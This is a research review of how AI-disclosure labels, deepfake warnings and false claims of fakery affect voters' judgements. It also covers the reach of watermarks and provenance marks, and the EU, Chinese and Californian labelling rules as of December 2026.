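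AI labels on political adverts hurt the candidates behind them. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen calls the effects "pretty small", partly because some viewers never noticed the label. The partisan pattern was the reverse of what his team had predicted. People lowered their ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not of candidates from the opposing party, whom they already rated so low that there was little room to fall.

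Partisans did penalise a candidate from their own side, at least when the candidate was a stranger running for county commission. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they excuse anything their own side does.

The biggest surprise for the team came from attack adverts. Without a notice, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. With one, the attacker's ratings fell and the target's stayed the same. (Fake footage can also harm the person it depicts, as the deepfake experiments found, but in this case the notice did nothing to help or harm the target.)

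Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a more recent test by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. The foundation made two versions of an advert for a fictional mayoral candidate from the same script, one of which used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Approval dropped sharply when the notice appeared, even on the version made without AI. Larger type made the loss of trust worse, and people who knew more about technology were less likely to report losing trust.

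Consultants have an obvious interest in finding that disclosure rules are a bad idea. AAPC's *Disclosed But Not Understood* presents the involvement of "the professionals who create and test political messages" as a strength, and their involvement may help make the adverts realistic. But the published accounts give no sample size and no figure for the drop. The dial also measures approval only at the moment the words appear, and the effect could fade by the next sentence, well before polling day. Still, the design is good and the result fits the university study, so the direction of the effect is worth taking seriously, even though its size is unknown.

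#### Deceptive AI use by a real party

The penalty disappears with real parties. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some read about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and the rest were told nothing. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own side's deception were more likely to say that it broke the rules of fair campaigning, but they did not like their party any less. Independents and opponents did not like the deceptive party any less either, and statistical tests ruled out any substantial shift in any group.

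Participants directed their disapproval at the technology instead. In a related experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who had read about AI deception in campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing.

Jungherr and colleagues ran these experiments in June 2024 using short written descriptions, and watching a deepfake might provoke more anger than reading about one. They also asked about the party, although the misconduct was by individual candidates. A Democrat can be disgusted by one candidate's fake video without thinking any worse of a party that has thousands of other candidates. The study is strong evidence that one candidate's deception doesn't harm the party's reputation, but much weaker evidence about what happens to the candidate.

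#### Is the penalty ever collected?

Voters can penalize a candidate for using AI only if they know about it. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software over websites, X posts and emails from 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. They found that AI-generated material increased significantly and that campaigns using it often didn't disclose it. Much of this material was probably harmless campaign text that no state requires anyone to label, and detectors make mistakes.

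In a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, only 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic consultants thought it was ethical to make an advert entirely with AI without telling the public.

No study seems to have measured yet whether AI adverts lost anyone votes in the November 2026 midterms. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly $80 million was spent broadcasting such adverts during that election cycle, so many campaigns evidently thought the risk worth taking. In a forecast to Walker, Sarah Kreps said that Ken Paxton's synthetic version of his opponent could tie Paxton to a wider backlash against AI.

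### Deception, AI or going negative?

Voters could be punishing three different things in these experiments, and the designs only partly separate them.

Dislike of AI is the best-supported explanation. The consultants' notice lowered approval of an advert that contained no AI and whose script was unchanged, so a false message can't have been the reason. The penalty in the university's study applied to harmless uses of AI as well as deceptive ones, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, a digest of press coverage. In a survey of 1,199 Americans by Jungherr and colleagues, 68% said that deepfakes attacking an opponent violated norms, but 55% said the same of using AI for campaign writing, so people judged deception only somewhat more harshly.

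However, a viewer who reads "manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" may well take it to mean "this is a lie", because "manipulated" is practically an accusation. In that case the viewer is still punishing deception, but they have inferred it from a label and it may never have happened.

Viewers rated attacker and target equally when the negative advert carried no notice, which could mean that the attack hurt neither candidate or that it hurt both by the same amount. Only a comparison with a positive advert for the same candidate would show which. The notice may do more harm on an attack advert because viewers then suspect that someone has manufactured the evidence against the target, which makes the attack seem unfair as well as unpleasant.

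An experiment could test whether being caught in a falsehood costs a politician support by using eight versions of one advert, each either true or false, made with AI or with ordinary editing, and praising the candidate or attacking the opponent. Viewers would need to learn which claims were false from a fact-check rather than guess from a label. Running the experiment once with an invented candidate and once with a politician viewers already know would also help, because knowing the politician might affect support more than the other three factors combined.

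### Why staying loyal can be reasonable

Viewers know only the face, party and 30-second advert of an invented candidate for county commission, so a warning on the advert is a large share of what they know about the candidate. Trump's supporters in 2016 had views on immigration, judges, taxes and Hillary Clinton, so a fact-check about unemployment in Ohio was only one of many things that could affect their support.

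Suppose two voters score candidates out of 100 on honesty and policies, with honesty counting for 20% of the total and policies for 80%. A fact-check cuts one candidate's honesty score from 50 to 40, while the opponent's stays at 45. The loyal voter rates the candidate's policies at 80 and the opponent's at 30, and the undecided voter gives both 50. After the fact-check, the loyal voter still prefers the candidate, 72 to 33, but the undecided voter switches to the opponent, 49 to 48.

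| Voter | Candidate before | Candidate after | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 74 | 72 | 33 |
| Undecided | 50 | 48 | 49 |

Both voters care equally about honesty and mark the candidate down by two points, but only the undecided voter switches. The loyal voter would still give the candidate a total of 64, nearly twice the opponent's, even if the candidate's honesty score fell to zero. A researcher looking at this voter's ballot would see no effect of the fact-check and might report that the voter doesn't care about the truth.

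A correction may not lower the honesty score by much either, because it shows that a statement was false, not that the politician lied. Shorten, for example, might have misread a table about commuting. Voters who expect politicians to mislead them have also already allowed for this in their scores. Swire and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% said that campaign information sometimes seemed misleading or false.

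This defence works best in a general election, where the alternative is a candidate with opposite policies. In November 2015, Trump's supporters could have moved to another Republican and kept most of what they wanted, yet the corrections barely changed their intention to vote for him. The four true statements shown alongside the false ones may explain this. Supporters may also have liked that he broke the establishment's rules in public, or thought that none of the other 13 Republican candidates would really fight for them.

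Unchanged support is therefore poor evidence that voters are indifferent to truth. A better test would be a choice between candidates who differ only in honesty, such as a primary in which both have the same platform and voters have just learned that one of them was lying. If voters still had no preference, their indifference would be hard to explain charitably.

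## Do labels and talk of fakes weaken trust in real evidence?

When a platform labels some images as AI-made, viewers may conclude that the unlabeled ones are genuine, an inference researchers call implied authenticity. They may also doubt true stories that are illustrated with AI images. The more people hear about deepfakes, the easier it may become for someone caught on a real recording to claim that it is fake.

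### Implied authenticity

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, report a preregistered experiment with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant looked at 12 posts in the style of Instagram. Six had real news photographs, and six had pictures that someone had generated or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of each person's six fakes, chosen at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place. On a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings differed from the control group's like this:

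| Image | Change in belief that the event happened |
|---|---|
| Fake labelled "AI-generated" | −9.1 |
| Fake labelled "Misleading" | −9.3 |
| Fake without a label | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Genuine photograph | +2.4 |

The two German labels lowered belief by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, whereas in the American work by Wittenberg and colleagues, some harm-based labels did more than "AI-generated". Both German labels included a notice that the post contained AI-generated media, and the "Misleading" version only added that it might mislead, which may explain the near tie. The question also favoured the AI label, because people who know that AI made the picture of Tyson with the flag have most of what they need to decide whether the scene took place.

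People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 1.9 points higher overall (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.1), about a fifth of the direct effect. Much of the increase may have been in ratings of genuine photographs, where it does no harm, but Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to show that ratings rose more for genuine photographs than for fakes.

It was also reasonable for participants to trust the unlabelled images more. Six of the 12 images were fake and three of those were labelled, so only three of the nine unlabelled images were fake. A viewer who knew this should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled image was genuine from 50% to 67%. Participants didn't know how many fakes were unlabelled, and their ratings rose by only two points. On a real feed, the correct adjustment would usually be tiny. If 5% of images are fake, labelling half of the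 fakes only lowers the share of fakes among unlabelled images from 5% to 2.6%.

The inference is dangerous when labels miss the most harmful fakes. In an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that 58% of the AI content the researchers identified carried a label or another visible disclosure. When they searched for risky subjects such as war, migrants or the police, the share was only 20% to 50%, depending on the platform.

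The German results allow a rough estimate of what share of fakes a platform must label to do more good than harm. If it labels a share *c*, average belief in fakes changes by −9.2*c* + *s*(1 − *c*), where *s* is the extra belief in each unlabelled fake. The table uses two estimates of *s*, one for unlabelled fakes alone and a more precise one for all unlabelled images.

| Share of fakes labelled | Change in average belief if *s* = 1.1 | Change in average belief if *s* = 1.9 |
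|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 20% | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| 50% | −4.1 | −3.7 |

On these figures, labelling does more good than harm once it covers a large enough share of fakes, somewhere between 11% and 17%. Even the worst coverage in the audit is just above that threshold. But the calculation assumes that all fakes are equally harmful, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to remove the hidden signals that trigger a label. If labels mostly appear on harmless fantasy pictures while war fakes go unlabelled, average belief in fakes could fall while belief in the dangerous ones rises.

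Results for text are mixed. In an earlier study that Pawelczyk and colleagues use for comparison, fact-checking labels lowered belief in flagged headlines and raised belief in unflagged ones by about a third as much. Adding "Verified" labels to some of the headlines eliminated this increase, presumably because readers no longer took a missing warning as approval. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect from AI labels on headlines.

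### True stories with AI pictures

*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, tested labels on both true and false claims. The 1,354 participants judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and the last group saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

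| Post | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More correct |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer correct |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer correct |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

Participants seem to have taken labelled claims as false and unlabelled claims as true. The benefit of labelling was small. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one.

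Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Those who saw labels averaged 0.41 on a standard measure of this ability, compared with 0.47 for those who didn't (p = 0.046). At those scores, someone with no leaning towards either answer would be right about 58% of the time with labels and 59% without.

The increased belief in false claims shown with human-made images deserves the most attention, because putting a false caption on a real photograph is one of the oldest and easiest ways to mislead people. AI labels don't apply to real photographs, and this experiment suggests that labels elsewhere on the feed make these false captions slightly more convincing.

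The design may, however, exaggerate the harm of relying on labels. Half of the AI images came with true claims, so a correct label gave no clue about whether the claim was true. The researchers couldn't find enough such posts on fact-checking sites and had to rewrite false captions to make them true. Treating the label as a warning will help more often than it did here if most realistic AI images in news posts accompany false claims, though it will help less if newsrooms start using AI illustrations routinely. The researchers also told participants to identify false claims, which may have encouraged them to use any clue they could find.

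Participants relied on the labels without trusting them much. Among those who saw only correct labels, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images and 49% thought they had seen human-made images labelled as AI, though they were shown neither. The questions may have suggested these errors to them. Even so, about three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

Other experiments have found a similar penalty for accurate content. The Chinese study of health posts by Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang found it with claims taken from an official website that debunks rumours, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which an AI label made no significant difference to credibility, but the penalty appears often enough that anyone labelling accurate content should expect the label to make some readers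 doubt it.

### Warnings that deepfakes exist

An AI label at least applies to a particular item, whereas a general warning that fakes exist leaves people to work out for themselves which videos are fake, and they do this badly.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), British participants watched five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. In a group that saw only genuine clips, 34.1% reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% in a group whose fourth clip was a high-quality deepfake, so the fake raised no extra suspicion. A third group saw the set with the deepfake after being told that at least one clip was fake. Only 21.6% of them picked only the deepfake, and nearly half picked more than one clip, so they wrongly flagged at least one genuine video.

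Viewers had some ability to spot the fake, though a fair number also accused real clips. Of the whole group, 21.6% picked the right clip, but only about half picked a single clip. Roughly two in five of those people must therefore have been right, twice the 20% expected from picking one of five clips at random.

This result doesn't show how much of the suspicion came from the warning. The unwarned groups had to say whether anything seemed odd, while the warned group had to name the fakes, and the phrase "at least one" encouraged people to name several. Lewis and colleagues cite better evidence from Ternovski and colleagues, who found that telling people about deepfakes made them disbelieve both real and fake videos. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, viewers also became less sure of a man's guilt when a warning wrongly described his genuine confession as a deepfake.

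Lewis and colleagues use a formula to show why extra suspicion can backfire. Let π be the share of videos that are fake, *f* the share of fakes that a viewer correctly doubts, and *g* the share of genuine videos that the viewer correctly trusts. When the viewer doubts a video, the probability that it really is fake is:

*f*π / [*f*π + (1 − *g*)(1 − π)]

As long as most videos are real, a warning that makes people equally more suspicious of everything will mostly damage trust in real ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 videos are fake, and that a viewer doubts 60% of the fakes and 20% of the real videos. The viewer catches 30 fakes and wrongly doubts 190 real videos. If a general warning raises those rates to 80% and 40%, the viewer catches 10 more fakes but wrongly doubts another 190 real videos. The share of the viewer's suspicions that are correct falls from about 14% to less than 10%.

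Specific warnings do less damage to trust in true stories than general ones, according to research on news headlines cited by Lewis and colleagues. Viewers must still trust whoever issued the warning, because looking harder at the video won't tell them whether it is real. LeeYouk worries that spectacular AI pictures of wars and disasters may raise people's expectations, so that genuine footage looks unimpressive. This argument is plausible, but it is not a research finding.

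### The liar's dividend

Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. As the public learns how realistic deepfakes have become, such denials should get easier to believe.

Politicians were dismissing real evidence as fake before AI made convincing forgeries easy to produce. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives two examples from 2017. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real. When Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, was asked about pictures of police violence in Catalonia, he said he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". Some old photographs may well have been circulating, and a few fakes make it easier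 to cast doubt on everything else, but they wouldn't have made the new pictures false.

Schiff and colleagues tested whether these denials work in five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read a transcript of the remark, and others watched the video. The politician then either made no response or dismissed the story in one of two ways:

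- **Informational uncertainty:** the politician argues that nobody can tell what is true any more. In the experiment, the statement included the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there".
- **Oppositional rallying:** the politician blames opponents and appeals to supporters. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, quotes a version in which the politician complains that opponents "would say anything to hurt me" and adds that supporters can tell who their real ally is.

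The researchers measured support by combining four answers about whether participants would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each denial raised support, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

| Scandal and denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, uncertainty | 0.19 SD | 0.24 SD |
| Text, rallying | 0.15 SD | 0.21 SD |
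| Video, uncertainty | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Video, rallying | no significant gain | 0.14 SD |

Across the four experiments that made this comparison, the average gain after a text scandal was 0.17 standard deviations for uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either short denial.

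#### Text and video

The denials worked well against transcripts but mostly failed against recordings of the same remarks. People probably find it harder to dismiss something they have watched. The denials also differed, since a politician can dispute a transcript just by saying the story is false, but disputing a video means suggesting that somebody made a deepfake.

The transcripts were also easier to deny than most news reports, because the researchers had removed most clues about which outlet was behind the story. A reader who knows that a respected newspaper has two witnesses and a copy of the tape has much more reason to doubt the politician.

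The result for video is the most likely to be out of date. The rallying denial did help against a video in the November 2022 experiment, by which time the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen to 8%, from 22% in the first experiment. Schiff and colleagues point out that awareness wasn't the only change, since the later experiment came just after the midterm elections and recruited participants from a different website. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) suggests that such claims could become more effective as awareness grows. Anyone can now produce a realistic clip by typing a description, so it would be unwise to assume that video evidence still withstands false denials as well as it did in 2022.

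#### Does crying "fake" beat an ordinary denial?

One of the five experiments compared the uncertainty message with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The uncertainty message won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology (p = 0.012). It also left people 0.33 standard deviations less sure that the scandal was real, as one would expect, since an apology admits that it was.

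The comparison with a plain denial matters more to Chesney and Citron's theory. If widespread fakery helps liars, "this is misinformation" should work better than "I didn't do it". It did better by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.167). So the experiments show clearly that a politician gains by disputing a written story, but not that calling it misinformation adds to the gain. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may themselves have become more believable now that everyone knows about fakes, but only a comparison with an earlier period could show this.

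#### Can a fact-check remove the gain?

In the second experiment, the uncertainty denial alone raised support by about 0.08 standard deviations. The gain was close to zero among participants who read the denial followed by a fact-check that rejected it.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The gain was only borderline significant to begin with, and less than half of what the same denial gained after text scandals in the two experiments in the table, so the fact-check had little to remove. The fact-check also appeared immediately, whereas a real one might come days later and reach fewer people. And it followed only the uncertainty denial, so we can't tell whether a fact-check would work on supporters who had rallied round their politician.

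### When somebody else makes the accusation

People who aren't in a recording may also want to discredit it. In the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some supporters of Ukraine called a genuine video of Vladimir Putin a deepfake because his hand seemed to glitch near a microphone. According to Schiff and colleagues, a claim that a video showing Gabon's president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

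Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested this kind of accusation on 788 Dutch adults. Everyone watched a real clip of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU politician, promoting the European Green Deal, a set of climate policies. Some then read an invented fact-check, which claimed either that the video contained inaccurate statements or that it was a deepfake and "the climate lobby" had manipulated it to hide the truth.

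Both accusations made the genuine video less credible, by about the same amount. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's credibility on a seven-point scale averaged 4.37 with no accusation, 3.84 after the milder one and 3.78 after the deepfake claim. Participants in the main study found the deepfake claim less convincing than the milder accusation, yet it reduced the video's credibility about as much. An accusation may not need to be very believable to make people doubt a video.

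Trust in the video was still lower three days later. The drop was initially largest among people who already thought climate change was urgent, perhaps because those who didn't had little trust in the video to lose. But neither accusation had a detectable effect on support for the Green Deal, just as labels and fact-checks often left wider opinions unchanged.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. At the first stage of the main study, two groups differed significantly in how credible they found the video, even though they had seen the same material. The researchers analysed only people who returned for the second stage, and selective dropout may have made the groups less comparable.

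### Real doubt or a convenient excuse?

A false denial can protect a politician by making people unsure what happened. Suppose the video of the bribery confession in the earlier example is genuine. A viewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that it's fake will put the chance of guilt at 77%. If the politician's denial raises that 10% to 50%, the viewer, reasoning correctly from what they know, will lower the chance of guilt to 52%.

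A denial can also be useful among people who don't believe it. A loyal supporter may be certain that the video is real and still tell a friend that it's "obviously AI", because the denial gives them something to say. By calling a real video fake, the supporter knowingly endorses a falsehood, just as much as someone who passes off an AI picture as a photograph.

The experiments contain some evidence of real doubt. Three found no significant effect on belief in the scandal, but their questions were vague about which story participants were supposed to believe. In the fifth, Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. When the politician did not respond, 44% agreed, compared with 36% after the uncertainty denial and 35% after the rallying denial.

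Doubt probably can't explain the whole gain in support. Belief fell by about 0.15 standard deviations in that experiment, while support rose by an average of 0.17 to 0.21 across the experiments. If doubt explained the whole gain, each standard deviation of lost belief would have to add more than one standard deviation of support, which is implausible unless the question measured belief badly.

Party loyalty doesn't explain the added support very well either. After a text scandal, the rallying denial raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party, who had no reason to look for an excuse. Loyalty therefore accounts for at most the extra 0.11, and even that difference was not significant among participants who passed the attention checks. Some people may think better of a politician who fights back, whether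 or not they believe the denial.

Loyalty could matter far more outside the experiment. To avoid influencing real elections, the researchers used politicians who had left office and weren't running again, and few people still feel a strong need to defend them. A current president or party leader has millions of committed supporters and friendly media outlets that will repeat the denial. Supporters who repeat it without believing it also expose less partisan people to it repeatedly, and some of those people may develop real doubts.

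Researchers could separate doubt from excuse-making by following each kind of denial with a fact-check that participants accept, which should remove any support that came from doubt. If supporters agreed that the recording was real, with money at stake on their answer, and still told other people it was fake, doubt could not be the reason. Neither a better forensic report nor the cryptographic signatures that some cameras now attach to genuine footage would make a difference to them.

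## What do labelling and provenance rules assume about audiences?

Lawmakers in the European Union, China and California want AI-generated pictures to be labelled more or less automatically. An AI company marks what its generator produces, and a social media platform detects the mark and shows its users a notice. This process often fails before a notice reaches any viewer, so whether labels protect people depends on the engineering as well as on how viewers respond.

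### From a hidden mark to a visible label

AI companies mainly mark content with provenance data and watermarks. Provenance data is attached to a file and records which tool made it and how people edited it. The leading open standard, C2PA, adds a digital signature so that software can detect tampering with the record. A screenshot loses this data because it copies only the picture. To add a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, the generator makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. Watermarks usually survive more handling than provenance data, though heavy editing can destroy them.

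For a mark to reach a viewer as a label, five things have to go right:

1. The generator adds the mark.
2. The mark survives editing, messaging apps and screenshots.
3. The platform checks the upload and recognises the mark.
4. The platform displays a label where people can see it.
5. The viewer notices the label and understands it.

*Drowning in AI Slop* tested the third step on 21 September 2026. The test used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. All 17 were uploaded to three platforms, and the eight videos were also uploaded to YouTube, with nothing removed from the files. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

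| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

Missing marks explain only a few of the failures, because free tools could read marks in 15 of the 17 files, all but the two from a generator called Luma. Even without the Luma files, the platforms labelled only 34 of 52 uploads (65%). TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, although they had provenance data as well as a watermark. X labelled nothing made with Meta's, Adobe's or CapCut's tools. The percentages are rough because the test was small and used one account per platform, but it was also about as easy for the platforms as such a test can be.

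Most of the original marks were also missing when the researchers downloaded their posts from the platforms, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added new signals to the file showing that it had labelled the post. A user who saves a labelled video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore upload a file containing little that the second platform can read.

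Labelling was even less common among real posts on sensitive subjects. The researchers searched for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 48%. The abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count appears to include labels that creators added with the platform's own tool, so automatic detection may have caught fewer than a third. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so the figures probably exclude the most convincing fakes.

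Deepfakes in the sample with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. A label may not inform those viewers, because only 60% of AI labels on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were directly visible. Users had to open the post's description to find the rest.

### Signing genuine recordings

A camera can also mark its recordings as genuine. It calculates a short digital fingerprint of each file and signs that fingerprint with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the file came from such a camera and that nobody has altered it since. Editing software can add signed entries, such as a record that someone cropped the picture.

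Someone who wants to deceive others has good reason to remove an AI mark, but a news photographer wants to keep the signature on a photo. To get a valid signature on a fake, a forger would have to steal a key or point a signing camera at a screen showing the fake. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that a recording is genuine, while the absence of an AI mark is weak evidence.

How strongly a missing signature suggests that a video is fake depends on how many people sign their recordings. Suppose that 5% of videos are fake and that one fake in a thousand is fraudulently signed.

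| Genuine videos with a signature | Chance that a signed video is fake | Chance that an unsigned video is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 34% |

While few cameras sign their recordings, a missing signature is little reason to doubt a video. If nearly all cameras did, unsigned videos would deserve real suspicion, even though about two in three would still be genuine. People with old phones would lose out, as would witnesses who remove identifying data from their videos for safety.

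Viewers also can't tell from a signature what a recording means. A genuine photograph from another country or year would pass the check even with a false caption.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the main European rule on AI labels, is about marking synthetic content. *Recital 133* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of the law that give its reasons, includes cryptographic methods for proving "provenance and authenticity" among the techniques AI companies might use. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), companies don't have to record a file's full history. Article 50 also doesn't require camera makers to add cryptographic signatures.

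### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who has to act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that offer AI generators | Add machine-readable marks and provide a way to detect them |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platforms | Consider prominent markings as a way to reduce systemic risks |
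| China's 2025 labelling measures | AI companies, platforms and users | Add visible and hidden labels, and check uploads for them |
| California's AI Transparency Act | AI companies, later also large platforms and camera makers | Add hidden disclosures, then show provenance data to users |
| American state election laws | Campaigns and others who run political adverts | In many states, put a notice on adverts made with AI |

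Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators already on the market before that date until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The platform audit took place during this grace period, so better marking may since have raised the share of fakes with labels. But better marking can't fix the failures in the upload test, because nearly all the files there already had marks.

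Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small businesses. The Commission's guidelines on how to comply are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026 and was to adopt them formally once translations were ready, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

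A voluntary code of practice, published in June, contains more practical detail. Under the code, AI companies should generally use several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies that sign it can expect regulators to focus on whether they follow it (European Commission, *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency*, 2026).

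#### Who doesn't have to label anything?

If somebody in Europe made the picture of the girl and the puppy today, the company behind the generator would have to mark the file. But someone who made it as a hobby wouldn't have to label it, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. The European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

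Someone in Amy Kremer's position would have no duty under Article 50 either, even as a party official, because she only shared a picture that she hadn't made. A platform that only carries the picture would have no duty under the article either. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

The Digital Services Act fills part of the gap. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and public health. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on deceptive images, audio and video as one measure they can use. The provision covers fakes made with any technique, including ordinary editing software. The law doesn't make labelling compulsory, although *Drowning in AI Slop* notes that the Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend it. X doesn't require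 creators to label AI content, and Instagram's rule doesn't cover still images like the one Kremer shared.

Chinese measures in force since September 2025 require platforms to check uploads for a hidden label. If a platform finds no label but detects other signs of AI, it must tell users that the content is *suspected* to be AI-generated. This helps viewers who, like those in the bribery example, have to decide how much weight to give an uncertain warning.

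California's AB 853, passed in 2025, addresses the stripping of marks that the audit found. As enacted, from January 2027 it will forbid large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data and require them to show it to users. From 2028, manufacturers must let buyers of new cameras and phones mark what they record, so the law covers genuine recordings as well as synthetic ones.

American election laws differ in what they require notices to disclose to viewers. Researchers tested two of these notices using invented candidates. Florida's mentions only AI, so viewers have to work out whether the scene took place, while Michigan's states that it did not. Neither notice states whether the candidate holds the views that the advert attributes to them.

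### What are the labels for?

People defend labelling rules for at least four reasons, and only some of them depend on audiences changing their minds.

| Aim | Example in EU rules | What has to happen for it to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing deception | Visible labels on deepfakes | Viewers notice the label and revise what they believe |
| Respecting a right to know | Appeals to autonomy and consumer protection | Viewers can find out where content came from, whatever they do next |
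| Enabling detection and moderation | Machine-readable marks | Platforms, researchers and journalists can read the marks |
| Assigning responsibility | Fines, and named editors for some AI text | Somebody identifiable answers for the content |

The European Commission appeals to all four. It begins with deception, describing the purpose of Article 50 as reducing the risks of "impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale, and fraud". It then claims that telling people about AI origin "will help them take informed decisions". This is a mild form of the belief-updating model, since the information can only improve people's decisions if it changes their judgement.

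The clearest account of how audiences should use disclosure concerns chatbots. The European Commission says disclosure should let people "calibrate their trust" in what a chatbot tells them. The reasons given for marking and labelling content are less specific about the audience. Recital 133 argues that synthetic content threatens trust in information and that people therefore need ways to trace its origin. *Recital 134* asks professional users to disclose a deepfake's "artificial origin" but doesn't explain what viewers should do with that knowledge.

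In *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission goes further, saying that the transparency requirements help people recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". Recognising AI content is a belief about origin, the first of the four outcomes a label might change. Resisting manipulation often also depends on beliefs about the event and attitudes to the people involved, which didn't change automatically in the experiments on labels and warnings.

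The code has a more commercial objective. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) quotes its drafters as aiming to "improve the functioning of the internal market" and to encourage people to use trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and rights. Labels could serve the market aim by giving companies one set of rules across Europe, even if they never changed anyone's opinion of a politician.

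#### Marks for people who check

The marking duty in Article 50(2) requires little of ordinary viewers. The Commission lists regulators, researchers, the media, civil society organisations and platforms among the duty's beneficiaries, as well as the public. A newsroom can use a detection tool to check a suspicious video before broadcasting it, without its audience ever needing to see a label.

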